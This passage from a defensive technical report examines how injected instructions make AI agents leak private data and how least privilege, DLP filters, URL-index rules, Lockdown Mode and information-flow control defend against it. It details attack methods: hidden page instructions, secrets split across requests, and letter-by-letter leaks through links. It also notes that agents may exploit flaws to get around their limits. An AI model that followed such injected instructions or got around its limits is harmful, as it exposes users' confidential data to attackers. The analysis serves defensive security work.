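| Narrow permissions | Would have shrunk the theft | Could have prevented the spread to Vercel | Would have shrunk the reach to the files the agent needs |
| Delegation for the current user | Not available for anonymous website visitors | Already in use | Would have shrunk the reach to one user's files |
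| Token tied to an address or key | Address check prevented the theft at Okta | Could have prevented it, if Google had enforced the limit | Would have blocked use outside the agent, but not inside it |
| Short-lived access tokens | Little effect, because the thieves had refresh tokens | Little effect if the thief had a refresh token | Little effect, because the agent could fetch new ones |
| Faster revocation | Would have shortened the theft | Might have prevented the spread to Vercel | Would have ended access once somebody noticed |

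In the **Drift** breach, narrow permissions would have mattered most to customers that couldn't restrict access by IP address. If the token behind Cloudflare's chat window had been able to add a sales contact but not read support cases, the thief could not have exported the cases. A chat agent needs to read some contact details to recognise returning customers, so its token would still have exposed those. Salesloft cancelled the Salesforce connections on 20 August, three days after the export. Cancelling them by the 16th would have prevented the export, but no public account shows that Salesloft knew enough by then to do so.

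The **Context.ai** incident shows the weakness of delegation. The stolen token acted on behalf of one Vercel employee, as it should, but that employee had broad access and had granted the token all of it. Vercel could have set its Google Workspace to refuse such broad grants to unapproved apps. The central rules in the new MCP extension serve the same purpose, but they wouldn't have applied because the employee granted access through Google, not through an MCP server.

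In the Vertex AI experiment, the most useful change is Google's recommendation to replace the default identity with a narrower one. Tying the token to an address or key would have stopped the researchers from using it on another computer. But their malicious tool ran inside the agent, so it could have read the files there and returned them in the agent's answers. A cloud service perimeter wouldn't have stopped this either if those answers could leave it.

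### When the task needs the data

Least privilege reduces the number of secrets an AI component can reach, but it can't protect the ones its job requires. Dana's mail assistant has to read the email with the contract price because Dana asks about contracts, and if it also answers suppliers, it has to send mail. An administrator can give it its own identity, a token that lasts ten minutes, and access to only Dana's mailbox. An injected instruction can still make it send the price to the wrong supplier, because each request is within its permissions.

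Permissions on individual records can also fail to protect what an agent learns by combining those records. Suppose Dana may see the delivery schedule, the list of staff on leave and the supplier invoices. Together they might reveal that a factory is about to close, which Dana isn't supposed to know. Booth and colleagues ask how a system should decide whether a user may see such a combined answer. Existing access rules don't settle this because they apply to one record at a time.

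NIST adds that even an agent with strict limits may look for ways around them while pursuing its goal, by exploiting a software flaw or finding leftover credentials. A company therefore has to remove old credentials across its whole network, including from systems the agent was never meant to use.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say organisations should use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve no sensitive data. That would rule out Dana's assistant, along with most of the products in which researchers have found these flaws. A company that still wants such an assistant has to accept that the model will handle valuable data, so it needs to control where that data can go.

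## Can each outgoing request be checked before it is sent?

Even when an agent's job requires both private data and outside contact, software between the agent and the network can inspect each request before it is sent. The software can compare the destination with a list, search the request for secrets, or check whether the address existed before the conversation began.

### The Silent Egress experiment

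Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) compared such checks with the simpler remedy of telling the model to be careful in *Silent Egress*. Their agent previews any web address the user mentions by fetching the page and putting its title, description, text and links into the model's context. Site owners write the description mainly for search engines, and browsers don't display it, so a user who looks at the page won't see an instruction hidden in the description.

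The agent ran on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, with a fake API key in its context. In each run, the user asked for a summary of a web page that contained an instruction to send the key in a web request, supposedly to verify the connection. The researchers placed this instruction in one of four parts of the page, led the agent to the page directly or through redirects, and asked for the key whole or in four pieces. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times, for 480 runs.

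The agent sent a request to the attacker's server in 423 runs, or 88.1%. In 95% of these successful attacks, the answer the user saw looked harmless, so a filter on displayed answers would have missed nearly all of them. The agent made no such request in any of the 120 control runs with ordinary pages, which rules out random behaviour as the cause.

The 88.1% is the share of runs in which a request arrived, whether or not it contained the key. When the page asked for the whole key, a request arrived in 238 of 240 runs, and the first request contained sensitive data in 96.7% of runs. When the page asked for pieces of it, a request arrived in 185 of 240 runs, but the first request contained sensitive data in only 26.3% of runs.

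Lan and colleagues say they deliberately favoured the attacker by placing the key directly in the context, giving the model almost no standing instructions, and passing it the page's raw text. They also call their success rates a lower bound, because the injected instructions were simple. The setup raises the success rate while the simple instructions lower it, so 88% isn't an estimate for any real product.

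### What the defences did

The researchers then tested defences against the simplest attack, which put the instruction in the page's text and sent the key whole. Each row covers 30 runs.

| Defence | Agent tried to send a request | Request arrived |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Stricter system prompt | 67% | 67% |
| Delimiters around the page's content | 100% | 100% |
| Stricter prompt and delimiters | 57% | 57% |
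| Domain allowlist | 100% | 0% |
| Filter for suspicious addresses | 83% | 0% |
| Keyword filter | 23% | 0% |
| Entropy filter | 0% | 0% |
| All of these | 0% | 0% |

The stricter prompt told the model to treat web content as data and never as commands. This helped, but the model still followed the page's instructions in 20 of 30 runs. Adding delimiters reduced that to 17 runs, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Delimiters alone had no effect, as one would expect if they are just more tokens in the sequence.

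The allowlist's result of zero was certain in advance because the software compared domain names against a list of four, and the attacker's domain was not on it. The test is good evidence that a network block works even when the attack fools the model every time, but it did not cover relays or an attacker's account on an approved service. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can route data through legitimate domains.

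The filter for suspicious addresses was published as "redirect detection", but the attack used to test it had no redirects. The filter blocked certain domain endings and any address whose path contained one of five words. One of those words, "collect", was in the path of the researchers' own attack. This made the test easier to pass, because a real attacker would rename the page.

The attempt rates in the middle column are the most puzzling. These filters act after the model has written its request, so they shouldn't affect how often it tries. Yet attempts fell to 23% under the keyword filter and to zero under the entropy filter. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoids random-looking text while the entropy filter is active, but they describe no way for the model to know that a filter exists. For the keyword filter, they suggest that the model sometimes disguised the key. But a disguised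 key should have got past the filter and reached the server, and none did. Perhaps the software counted attempts differently under each defence, or the prompts differed in a way the paper doesn't mention. Until the drop is explained, the zeros for these two filters are weak evidence that they work.

### Newer models follow fewer injected instructions

Lan and colleagues argue that stronger models could do worse than Qwen, because they use tools more reliably and follow instructions more closely. Test results from 2026 mostly suggest the opposite. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8.

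OpenAI's results are less uniform. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes a low failure rate for attacks typed directly into the chat and a higher one for attacks that arrive through tools and outside content, as the Silent Egress attack does.

None of these tests used Lan's agent or instructions, so the figures aren't directly comparable with 88%. The gap is still too large to assume that Lan's rate applies to an agent with a current frontier model.

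Zero successes in 129 independent scenarios are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, since at that rate the chance of seeing none is still about 5% ($0.977^{129} \approx 0.05$). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that seeing no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish reliability in other settings, and the same applies here. A low average success rate can also hide individual attacks that often work. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email that outside researchers had reported the year before. The email posed as a routine follow-up about restructuring, and in testing it got ChatGPT to leak an employee's details half the time.

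If the 2.0% success rate from Gray Swan's test held for real targets, an attacker who made 15 attempts on each of 1,000 agents would succeed against about 20 of them. A better model reduces the number of bad requests, but a check outside the model has to stop the rest.

### Searching a request for secrets

Data loss prevention (DLP) software inspects outgoing content and blocks or reports whatever looks sensitive. The two content filters in Lan's test are simple versions of it.

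A **keyword filter** blocks requests that contain certain words. Lan's filter blocked any address containing "password", "token", "secret" or a few similar terms. This works when the address includes a word that labels the secret, as with the paper's example key, which contains the words "secret" and "API key". Most real keys are strings of random characters, so the filter would miss one sent without such a label. It also blocked "auth", which occurs in "author", so it would block many harmless pages. Better products look for formats, such as the check digit in a card number or the fixed letters at the start of some providers' keys.

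An **entropy filter** looks for randomness. If $p_i$ is the share of a string made up by its $i$-th distinct character, the string's entropy in bits per character is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

A string of identical letters scores 0, and a string of $n$ characters that are all different scores $\log_2 n$, the maximum for that length. Lan's filter blocked values longer than 10 characters that scored above 4.0. But $\log_2 16 = 4$, so no value of 16 characters or fewer can exceed the threshold, and many passwords are that short. The paper's 20-character example key scores about 3.85, so the filter as described would have let it through. This makes the reported zero even harder to explain.

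Lowering the threshold would cause false alarms. The phrase "quarterly-delivery-schedule", which could easily appear in an ordinary web address, scores about 3.68. A threshold between that score and the key's would flag the key and not the phrase, but the margin is narrow, and other harmless addresses would be flagged. Neither filter would catch Dana's contract price, because it contains no suspicious word and its five digits look like any other number.

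### Splitting a secret across requests

An attacker can also get past a DLP filter by making each request too small to look suspicious. In the split version of Lan's attack, instructions on the page make the agent split the key into four pieces and send each in a separate request, numbered so that the attacker's server can reassemble them. A four-character piece can pass for a page number or a language code. Lan's entropy filter wouldn't examine a string that short, and a filter that searches for the complete key would find no match.

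Splitting the key makes the attack less reliable, because the model has to follow longer instructions and keep track of the pieces. A request arrived in 77% of the split runs, compared with 99% when the page asked for the whole key. The paper defines a completion rate, the share of runs in which every piece arrives, but doesn't report it, so it is unclear how often the attacker would have received a usable key.

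The paper's main measure of stealth is also inconsistent. In the split runs, sensitive data appeared in the first request 26.3% of the time, but somewhere in the first three requests only 15.8% of the time. That is impossible under the paper's own definition, because the first three requests include the first. The headline claim that splitting cuts leakage in a single request by 73% is based on this measure. The researchers also did not run the DLP filters against the split attack, but their conclusion that splitting defeats such filters is still right for filters like theirs, because it follows from the length limits.

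To catch a split secret, software has to look at a session's requests together. It can join everything the agent has sent to one site and search the result, or limit how much new text the agent may send to a site it hasn't used before. Lan and colleagues recommend correlating requests and setting rate limits, but didn't test either. A model that follows an attacker's instructions can still encode the secret before splitting it, and software can't anticipate every code.

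DLP is therefore better at catching accidents than attacks. An agent that pastes a working key into a public comment by mistake has no reason to disguise it, so GitHub's check for keys in tool calls suits that case well.

### Loading only addresses that already exist

Software often can't tell whether a piece of text is secret, but it can tell whether a web address is older than the conversation. OpenAI uses this to protect ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes the procedure:

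1. A crawler, a program that visits public web pages as a search engine does, records the addresses it finds. It has no access to users' conversations or accounts.
2. When an agent is about to load a page or an image automatically, software compares the full address with this record.
3. If the address matches exactly, the agent loads it.
4. If it doesn't match, the software either tells the agent to try another site or shows the user a warning before anything opens.

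Suppose a stranger's email gets the model to add the contract price to a web address. The crawler has almost certainly never seen the resulting address, so the software holds the request back, however the email is worded and even if the price is encoded.

The rule also blocks requests that leak data through an allowed domain, which a list of domains would miss. EchoLeak's request went to Teams, which was on Microsoft's list, but the full address included the stolen data and so would have matched nothing in a public index. The rule would also have blocked an attack on the email app Superhuman, described in Willison's *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*. The app's security policy allowed images from Google's document site, which also hosts Google Forms, and these forms can save data sent in an address. An email containing injected instructions could therefore make the app send the user's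 messages to the attacker's form. Superhuman has fixed this flaw.

A public index will lack some pages that people legitimately open, such as those published minutes ago, documents behind a login and private sharing links, so users will see some warnings about harmless addresses. OpenAI rejects lists of trusted sites partly because frequent warnings teach people to click through them, and its own rule has a milder version of this problem.

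OpenAI took almost three years to reach this design. According to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, Rehberger reported the image leak in early 2023, and OpenAI added a check that December without explaining how it judged an address safe. Rehberger found ways around the check and discovered that the macOS and iOS apps didn't have it. OpenAI strengthened it around August 2025. Rehberger calls the current rule a significant improvement but warns that a developer who doesn't know about it could build a feature without it.

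### What a choice between addresses reveals

An agent can leak data without writing a new address if the attacker supplies enough addresses in advance. *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack* describes ZombieAgent, an attack by the security company Radware on an earlier version of OpenAI's restriction. The injected instructions gave ChatGPT a set of addresses that each ended in a different letter or digit. The agent spelled out the stolen data by opening them in the right order. OpenAI responded by restricting which links from emails ChatGPT may open, partly using a public index.

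The index makes this harder, because the attacker's pages must be in it before the attack. But Embrace The Red points out that anyone with a fairly large blog probably already has 36 indexed pages, enough to assign one to each letter and digit. OpenAI acknowledges this leak in its technical paper. If the attacker has $N$ indexed pages, each page the agent opens can reveal up to $\log_2 N$ bits, which is about 5.2 bits for 36 pages and 12 bits for 4,096.

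| Stolen data | Size | Loads with 36 pages | Loads with 4,096 pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| A price up to one million | 20 bits | 4 | 2 |
| A random 40-character key of letters and digits | 238 bits | 47 | 20 |
| A 2,000-character email, without compression | 16,000 bits | 3,095 | 1,334 |

The rule therefore protects long documents well but gives short secrets little protection. Few users would notice an agent opening four blog posts during a research task.

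Rehberger suggests forbidding the agent from loading the same address twice in a session, or answering repeated requests from a stored copy. The attacker could then no longer reuse the page for "e" each time the letter comes up. But with a separate set of 36 pages for each position, an attacker could still receive a 20-character password of lowercase letters and digits, using 720 pages instead of 36. Limiting how many pages an agent may open on one unfamiliar site would be more effective. With a limit of five loads and a site of 4,096 pages, the attacker could learn at most 60 bits, which is enough for a price but not for the key in the table. The limit would also interrupt an agent reading a long manual spread over many pages.

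### Claude's rule, and the gap Ayush Paul found

Anthropic's web-fetch tool for Claude applies a similar idea without an index. According to Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, Claude can open only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, for example in the user's message or in search results. If an injected instruction gets Claude to build an address out of private data, the tool refuses to fetch it because the address appears only in Claude's own output. Claude can still open a page no crawler has seen if the user pastes a link to it.

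The protection then depends on which parts of the conversation can supply an allowed address. When the tool came out in September 2025, Willison objected that developers often paste untrusted text into what the software treats as the user's message. An address in a pasted email from a stranger would count as one the user supplied. He still thought the ban on addresses composed by Claude would stop the most common attacks.

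The ban didn't stop an attack that Ayush Paul demonstrated in 2026. As Willison (2026) explains, Claude's chat app also let the tool follow links on pages it had already fetched. Paul built a website that claimed to need the user's name and offered a link for each letter of the alphabet so that Claude could spell it. Claude opened the link for the first letter, received a page with another set of links, and continued letter by letter. Each address had appeared in the conversation before Claude opened it, so the software allowed every step. Paul's server received the user's name, home city and employer, which Claude had in its memory of past chats. The site showed these pages only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, so a person checking the link would have seen nothing odd.

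Choosing one of 26 links reveals $\log_2 26 \approx 4.7$ bits, close to the figure for OpenAI's rule. But the attacker's preparation is much easier, because Paul's server could generate new links during the conversation, whereas under OpenAI's rule the pages have to be in the index beforehand.

Anthropic declined to pay a bounty because it had already found the problem internally. It fixed the problem in the chat app by no longer letting the tool follow links from pages it has fetched. According to Anthropic's current developer documentation, *Web fetch 工具*, the API version still accepts addresses from earlier fetch results by default. Developers can now turn this off, and they have good reason to if their agents handle private data.

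According to the documentation, results from a developer's own tools also count as a source of permitted addresses, even if they repeat text that Claude wrote. If a tool runs Claude's code and returns its output, Claude can print an address containing private data and then fetch it. Developers can exclude that tool's results too. The fetch tool separately refuses any address that seems to contain a password or an API key, unless the user or the developer supplied the credential in a prompt.

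| | ChatGPT | Claude's chat app | Claude's API, default settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent may load | Addresses an independent crawler has seen | Addresses the user entered or a search returned | Also links from fetched pages and from the developer's tools |
| Any other address | Refusal or a warning | Refusal | Refusal |
| Easiest remaining leak | Choosing among the attacker's indexed pages | Choosing among search results | Choosing among links the attacker's server generates |

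Anthropic advises developers worried about exfiltration to turn the tool off, restrict it to known domains or limit the number of fetches. Fetches are unlimited by default, and a low limit would have stopped Paul's attack after a few letters.

### Warning the user about a link

When ChatGPT's software can't match an address, it either refuses the request or shows the user the address with a warning that the link is unverified and may share information from the conversation with another site. The user can then copy or open the link. OpenAI calls this mechanism Safe Url and uses it for page visits and bookmarks in its Atlas browser, and for searches and page visits in Deep Research, a feature that compiles long reports from the web. Programs that ChatGPT writes in its Canvas editor run in a sandbox that prompts the user for consent when they try to communicate unexpectedly.

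The warning displays the address, so Dana would probably stop after seeing the contract price at the end of it, but could miss the price if it were encoded. The letter-by-letter attack on indexed pages would not trigger a warning.

Lan and colleagues doubt that users can judge such requests, since an injected page can present the leak as a connectivity check. OpenAI replies, in effect, that few users will face the choice, because in most known cases the model refuses the attack first. If warnings are that rare, people may still read them. The agent can usually find another source when the software refuses an address, so a company building its own agent could ask users only about links they have chosen to click and refuse other such requests automatically.

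### Lockdown Mode

For people with more to lose, OpenAI offers a setting that removes most of these decisions. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it in February for business, education and health customers. In June the company began extending it to personal accounts. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the help page for the setting, lists what changes:

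| Feature | With Lockdown Mode on |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | Stored copies of pages only |
| Images in answers | ChatGPT may not display them or fetch them from the web |
| Deep Research and agent mode | Off |
| Programs written in Canvas | No network access |
| Downloading files for analysis | Off, though users can still upload files |
| Connected apps on personal accounts | No live access or changes where these conflict with the protections |

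Using stored pages prevents the leak that remains under the address rule, because the attacker's server receives no requests. However, it may leave search results out of date or missing.

Willison (2026) welcomed the design because it cuts off external communication with fixed rules, rather than relying on another AI system that an attacker could also fool. But he also concluded that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect against a determined attacker. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, said the mode is meant for people at elevated risk because of who they are or what data they handle, not for everyone. That advice is reasonable for someone planning a holiday, but less so for an ordinary employee such as Dana, who doesn't think of a mailbox full of contracts as an elevated risk.

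OpenAI doesn't guarantee that Lockdown Mode will stop data from leaving, and names connected apps, unforeseen combinations of features and newly discovered techniques as remaining risks. The mode doesn't keep injected instructions out of the model's context, so a malicious instruction in an uploaded file can still produce a wrong answer. It also doesn't change memory, conversation sharing or the use of chats for training.

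Lockdown Mode has no effect on network access in Codex, so a developer who turns it on and then gives Codex internet access has protected only the chat. OpenAI labels that Codex setting "Elevated Risk", as it does some other network features. It plans to remove the label from each feature once the protections for that feature are good enough.

People with personal accounts can switch the mode off for a single chat, which is convenient when a task needs live browsing. However, an injected instruction could make ChatGPT tell the user that the task requires switching the mode off. Nobody has reported such an attack. In companies with managed accounts, administrators assign the mode through roles, and only an administrator can remove someone from a role.

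Those administrators also decide which apps stay connected, because Lockdown Mode doesn't turn apps off in managed workspaces. OpenAI advises companies not to use apps they don't trust, and not to let even a trusted app write where an outsider might see the result. That advice would cover a comment on a ticket that a customer can open. Reading from a trusted app is less likely to leak data directly, but it brings in data that an attacker may want to send out through another app.

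Suppose Dana's company lets the assistant send email in this mode because it has to answer suppliers. This reopens a channel that checks on web addresses don't cover, and emails are supposed to contain information from the conversation. A reply with the delivery date and a reply with the highest price the company will pay would both go to the same approved supplier and look like normal business. To block only the reply with the price, the software would have to track which document each figure came from and who is allowed to see it.

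## Can tracking where data came from stop it from leaving?

*Information-flow control* (IFC) uses the history of data to decide whether it may leave. Software labels each piece of data when the agent reads it, passes the label on to anything the agent produces from that data, and checks the labels before allowing an action. The idea comes from 1970s research on ordinary programs.

### Labels and the two rules

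A label has two parts. The first is the set $R$ of people who may read the data. The second records whether the data is trusted, meaning that no outsider could have written or altered it. When an agent produces $z$ from $x$ and $y$, only people who may read both sources may read the result:

$$R_z = R_x \cap R_y$$

The result is trusted only if $x$ and $y$ both are.

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example without an attacker. An agent is answering Alex's emails. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who isn't supposed to see the figures yet, has emailed to ask about them. Once the agent has read both emails, the permitted readers of anything it writes are {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so it can't answer Marco without asking Alex first. If Priya had copied Marco in, the agent could have replied to him without asking Alex.

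Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, set out two rules that later systems have adopted. The confidentiality rule lets an agent send a value $v$ to a set of recipients $P$ only if every recipient is a permitted reader:

$$P \subseteq R_v$$

The integrity rule says that untrusted content may not choose the action or the recipient. If $t_f$ is the label on the decision to act and $t_P$ the label on the choice of recipients, then

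$$t_f = t_P = \text{trusted}$$

The theft from Dana's mailbox breaks both rules. The stranger isn't allowed to read the contract price, and the stranger's email determined both the action and the address. The integrity rule allows untrusted text in a message, so the assistant may still send Dana's manager a summary of strangers' emails.

Some systems let data out if either rule is satisfied. The aim is to let Dana share a contract with a new supplier without allowing a stranger's email to trigger the disclosure. This is convenient, but it gives up the protection against mistakes. If the model misunderstands Dana's request and quotes the wrong figure, the email still goes out because the request was trusted. These systems must also require that the message text is trusted. Otherwise, an injected instruction could put the price into a message Dana requested.

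### How CaMeL handles Dana's requests

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, builds on a design that Willison proposed in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023). A *privileged* model plans the work and never sees untrusted data. A *quarantined* model reads the untrusted data and has no tools. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain that CaMeL adds an interpreter, ordinary software that runs the plan, records the sources and permitted readers of every value, and checks the rules at each tool call. If Dana asks for a summary of the morning's mail, it would go like this:

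1. The privileged model receives Dana's request and a list of tools, but no emails. It writes a short program that fetches the new messages, has the quarantined model summarise them, and shows Dana the summary.
2. The interpreter fetches the messages and labels them.
3. The quarantined model reads them, including the stranger's. It may well follow the stranger's instructions, but all it can do is return text.
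4. The interpreter gives that text the combined label of the messages and shows it to Dana.

The stranger needed the assistant to search for the contract and then load a web address. Neither step is in the program, and the email can't add one because the model that wrote the program never reads the email. The summary could still contain an image address that includes text from another of that morning's emails. To prevent this, the software has to treat displaying an answer as a way of sending data. Microsoft suggests treating links to hosts not on an allowlist as public channels, so that the confidentiality rule applies to them.

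A fixed program doesn't protect the values that pass through it. Nikolaou and colleagues describe a plan that reads a chat channel, has the quarantined model find Bob's email address in the messages, and sends Bob the time of a meeting. Anyone who can post in the channel can supply a different address. The program still runs as written, but the recipient's address now comes from an untrusted source, so a rule on recipients blocks the message.

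The labels can also distinguish a reply that gives the supplier the delivery date from one that reveals the highest price. Suppose Dana's company has marked its delivery schedule as readable by suppliers, and the memo with its highest price as readable only by Dana and the finance director. A reply based on the schedule can go out. If the quarantined model also read the memo, the interpreter blocks the reply, even if the model encoded the price. The reply is blocked even if the model left the price out, because the interpreter can't determine which parts of the input the model used.

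### How FIDES reads one bit at a time

CaMeL writes its whole plan before reading anything, whereas Microsoft's FIDES, built by Costa and colleagues, plans one step at a time. When a tool returns untrusted data, FIDES puts it in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool without reading it. It can also open the variable, but its context then counts as untrusted, and the integrity rule blocks consequential actions from then on.

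Suppose Dana asks for a calendar entry if any of the three latest emails requests a meeting. The planner needs to determine whether there is a request, so it has the quarantined model answer yes or no, and software enforces that format. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date and participants into another variable, which the planner passes to the calendar tool without reading it.

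An injected instruction can still cause a false report of a meeting or hide a real one, but a single yes or no can't carry an instruction to the planner to look up a contract. Strictly, the integrity rule forbids letting an untrusted email influence an action, even this way. Costa and colleagues therefore add each value's type to its label, so that a company can make an exception for yes-or-no answers and still refuse free text.

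### What the successors add, and the test results

Three systems from 2026 are designed to let agents complete some of the tasks that strict rules block. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents Prudentia, which extends FIDES by telling the planner about the labels and rules so that it can avoid breaking them. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) presents ELBA, in which the agent writes programs in Haskell. Haskell's type checker rejects programs that use forbidden operations, and an existing Haskell library tracks the labels as the programs run. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for a permitted way to continue after a rule blocks an action. The paper's corresponding author works for Archestra, a software vendor.

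Most of the tests use AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 simulated office, banking, travel and Slack tasks with attacks hidden in the data. Bench-Corp has 20 longer corporate tasks.

| System | Test | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed | Without the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | AgentDojo's Slack tasks, four 2026 models | 0 of 105 per model | About half as many as ELBA | Also 0 of 105 |
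| FIDES | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 0 | 50% | 84% of tasks, 152 attacks |
| Prudentia | AgentDojo, o3-mini | None, if users refuse bad requests | 59% without any approvals | 24% without any approvals |
| ELBA | The same Slack tasks and models, with forced attacks | 0 of 2,940 | 40–48% | 67–76% of tasks, 16–42% of attacks |
| APPA | Bench-Corp, three 2026 models | 0 of 600 | 88–90% | 90–93% of tasks, 30–40% of attacks |

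The FIDES percentages are plain averages over AgentDojo's four areas. Its two task percentages come from a test without attacks, and its two attack counts from a separate test with attacks. ELBA's task figures come from a test with attacks.

The zero for FIDES is partly a result of how the test data was labeled. Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it. A company doesn't know in advance which fields an attacker will use, so it has to mark far more fields as untrusted or risk missing one.

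AgentDojo's standard attacks have also become too easy to resist. Zhou and colleagues found that all four models withstood every one without any rules, and Kravchenko and colleagues left the benchmark out for this reason. The zero for CaMeL is therefore weak evidence. Zhou and colleagues gave ELBA a harder test by making its sub-agents always follow the attacker's instructions. ELBA's rules still stopped every attack, which is better evidence because it doesn't depend on how easily a model is fooled.

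Sources disagree about how much CaMeL reduces task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that it keeps "comparable task performance", whereas Kolluri and colleagues write that defences of this type complete up to 30% fewer AgentDojo tasks. The results for FIDES and ELBA fit the second account better. A stronger model can reduce the loss. FIDES completed 41% of the travel tasks with GPT-4o and 68% with the reasoning model o1, which handled the variables better. These defences also add delay, and *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) describes the existing methods as too slow for agents that have to respond quickly.

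Kolluri and colleagues object that these comparisons are unfair because the protected agent has to finish without help, while the unprotected one may take any action. Real products often ask the user before a consequential action, so they count how often each agent would have to ask. With the o4-mini model, Prudentia completed 73.2% of tasks with about 19 approvals, or roughly one for every four completed tasks. FIDES completed 75.7% but needed about 37 approvals.

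Whether IFC is a burden therefore depends on what it replaces. It would save work for staff who already have to approve every email and file change, but an agent that never asks for approval would complete fewer tasks or start interrupting its users. The approval counts come from runs without attacks and rest on the assumption that users would recognise and refuse a malicious request.

### Who writes the labels and rules

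Microsoft released FIDES in May 2026 as an experimental part of its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. According to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), a tool that nobody has labelled counts as trusted and public. If a developer forgets to label a tool that reads customer records, the agent can send those records anywhere. Microsoft asked developers whether the default should be stricter. APPA treats a missing label as unknown and blocks any sensitive action that depends on it unless an approved procedure can supply the label.

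Correct labels don't help if the rules are too loose. Kravchenko and colleagues also ran two FIDES configurations on Bench-Corp, and between 26% and 35% of attacks succeeded. They explain that the rules didn't cover several of the benchmark's requirements, such as the exact recipient of a document. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether APPA is the better design, but it shows how much security depends on the person who writes the rules.

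One Bench-Corp tool reads a confidential ledger and emails it in a single call. If the software checks only the data the agent has already read, it finds nothing confidential and allows the call. It must also account for what the tool will read, which requires an accurate description of the tool.

CaMeLoT, the system that Nikolaou and colleagues built on top of CaMeL, can catch some errors in a plan before any of it runs. It models every path the plan could take and checks each one against the rules, such as a rule that no message goes to an untrusted recipient. If a path breaks a rule, CaMeLoT sends that path back to the planner as feedback for a new plan. Because of how it simplifies loops, it can reject some safe plans.

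CaMeL and FIDES also assume that the tools themselves are honest. A malicious tool like the one in ContextLeak is outside their protection.

GitHub's MCP server has an optional setting that applies simple labels. It marks content from public repositories as public and untrusted, and content from private ones as private and trusted. When the labels are enforced, an agent that has read both kinds can't post in public, which would have stopped the theft that Invariant Labs demonstrated. Agents that use only public or only private repositories aren't blocked. The labels are approximate, so if a colleague pastes a stranger's bug report into a private repository, the agent will treat it as trusted. GitHub's command-line agent has experimental support for enforcing the labels, but not yet for other MCP servers.

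### When labels spread to everything

Combining labels can only make them stricter, so after an agent has read one confidential memo and one stranger's email, everything it writes is labeled confidential and untrusted, even a message unrelated to either. Researchers call this *label creep*.

In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated how sensitivity labels spread through teams of agents, without using a language model. They generated thousands of tasks, marked some tool calls as sensitive, and measured what share of all calls ended up with a sensitive label. Labels spread less when agents could contact each other directly, because no agent in the middle had to handle the data. Giving the sensitive tools to only a few agents also helped. But monitoring direct links takes a lot of work, since five fully connected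 agents have 10 links and twenty have 190. No arrangement stopped the spread, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need safe ways to relax labels.

*Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs the model actually used and keeps only their labels. In a test on AgentDojo with the small Qwen3-8B model, it removed half of the label creep and blocked all 34 attack calls, but it missed a real flow of data in 3.9% of runs. IFC is attractive mainly because its checks don't depend on a model's judgement, and this method gives up some of that certainty to let the agent do more.

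More precise labels, such as separate ones for the date and the price in one record, would help without any guessing. But they work only until the model processes the date and price together. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists how finely to label a model's context as an open problem, because a model processes text from many sources as a single stream.

APPA instead reads risky text in a disposable copy of the agent. The copy takes on the stricter labels and can return only a fixed form, such as a ticket number and one of a few severity levels. The original agent never sees the text, so it keeps its permissions. With GPT-5.6 Luna, APPA completed almost 90% of Bench-Corp tasks when it used these copies and 56.5% when it didn't. The form limits how much an attacker can send, but the answers can still be false, so a company has to decide whether to trust them.

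### When untrusted text has to choose the action

Dana might forward a customer's to-do list and ask the assistant to carry it out. The assistant would then have to choose its actions based on untrusted text, which the integrity rule forbids. In about 43% of AgentDojo's Slack tasks and 44% of its banking tasks, but only 5% of its office tasks, the right actions depend on what the agent reads. Costa and colleagues found that FIDES failed many of the banking tasks for this reason, as it was designed to.

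Prudentia lets the user vouch for a document. If an email that looks harmless lists ten tasks, Dana can approve the email once instead of approving ten actions. This saves time but is risky, because Dana would also be vouching for any text hidden in the email. Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of these approval screens to future work.

ELBA lets a sub-agent read the list and keep its tools, but gives it no more authority than the list's author has. The sub-agent could then do jobs that any outsider may request, such as replying to the customer, but couldn't open a private file and send it out.

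The problem is worse for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard et al., 2026) adapts CaMeL to these agents by having the planner prepare for everything that might appear on the screen. The plans had about 40 branches on average, versus 4 for AgentDojo tasks. The adapted agent kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks.

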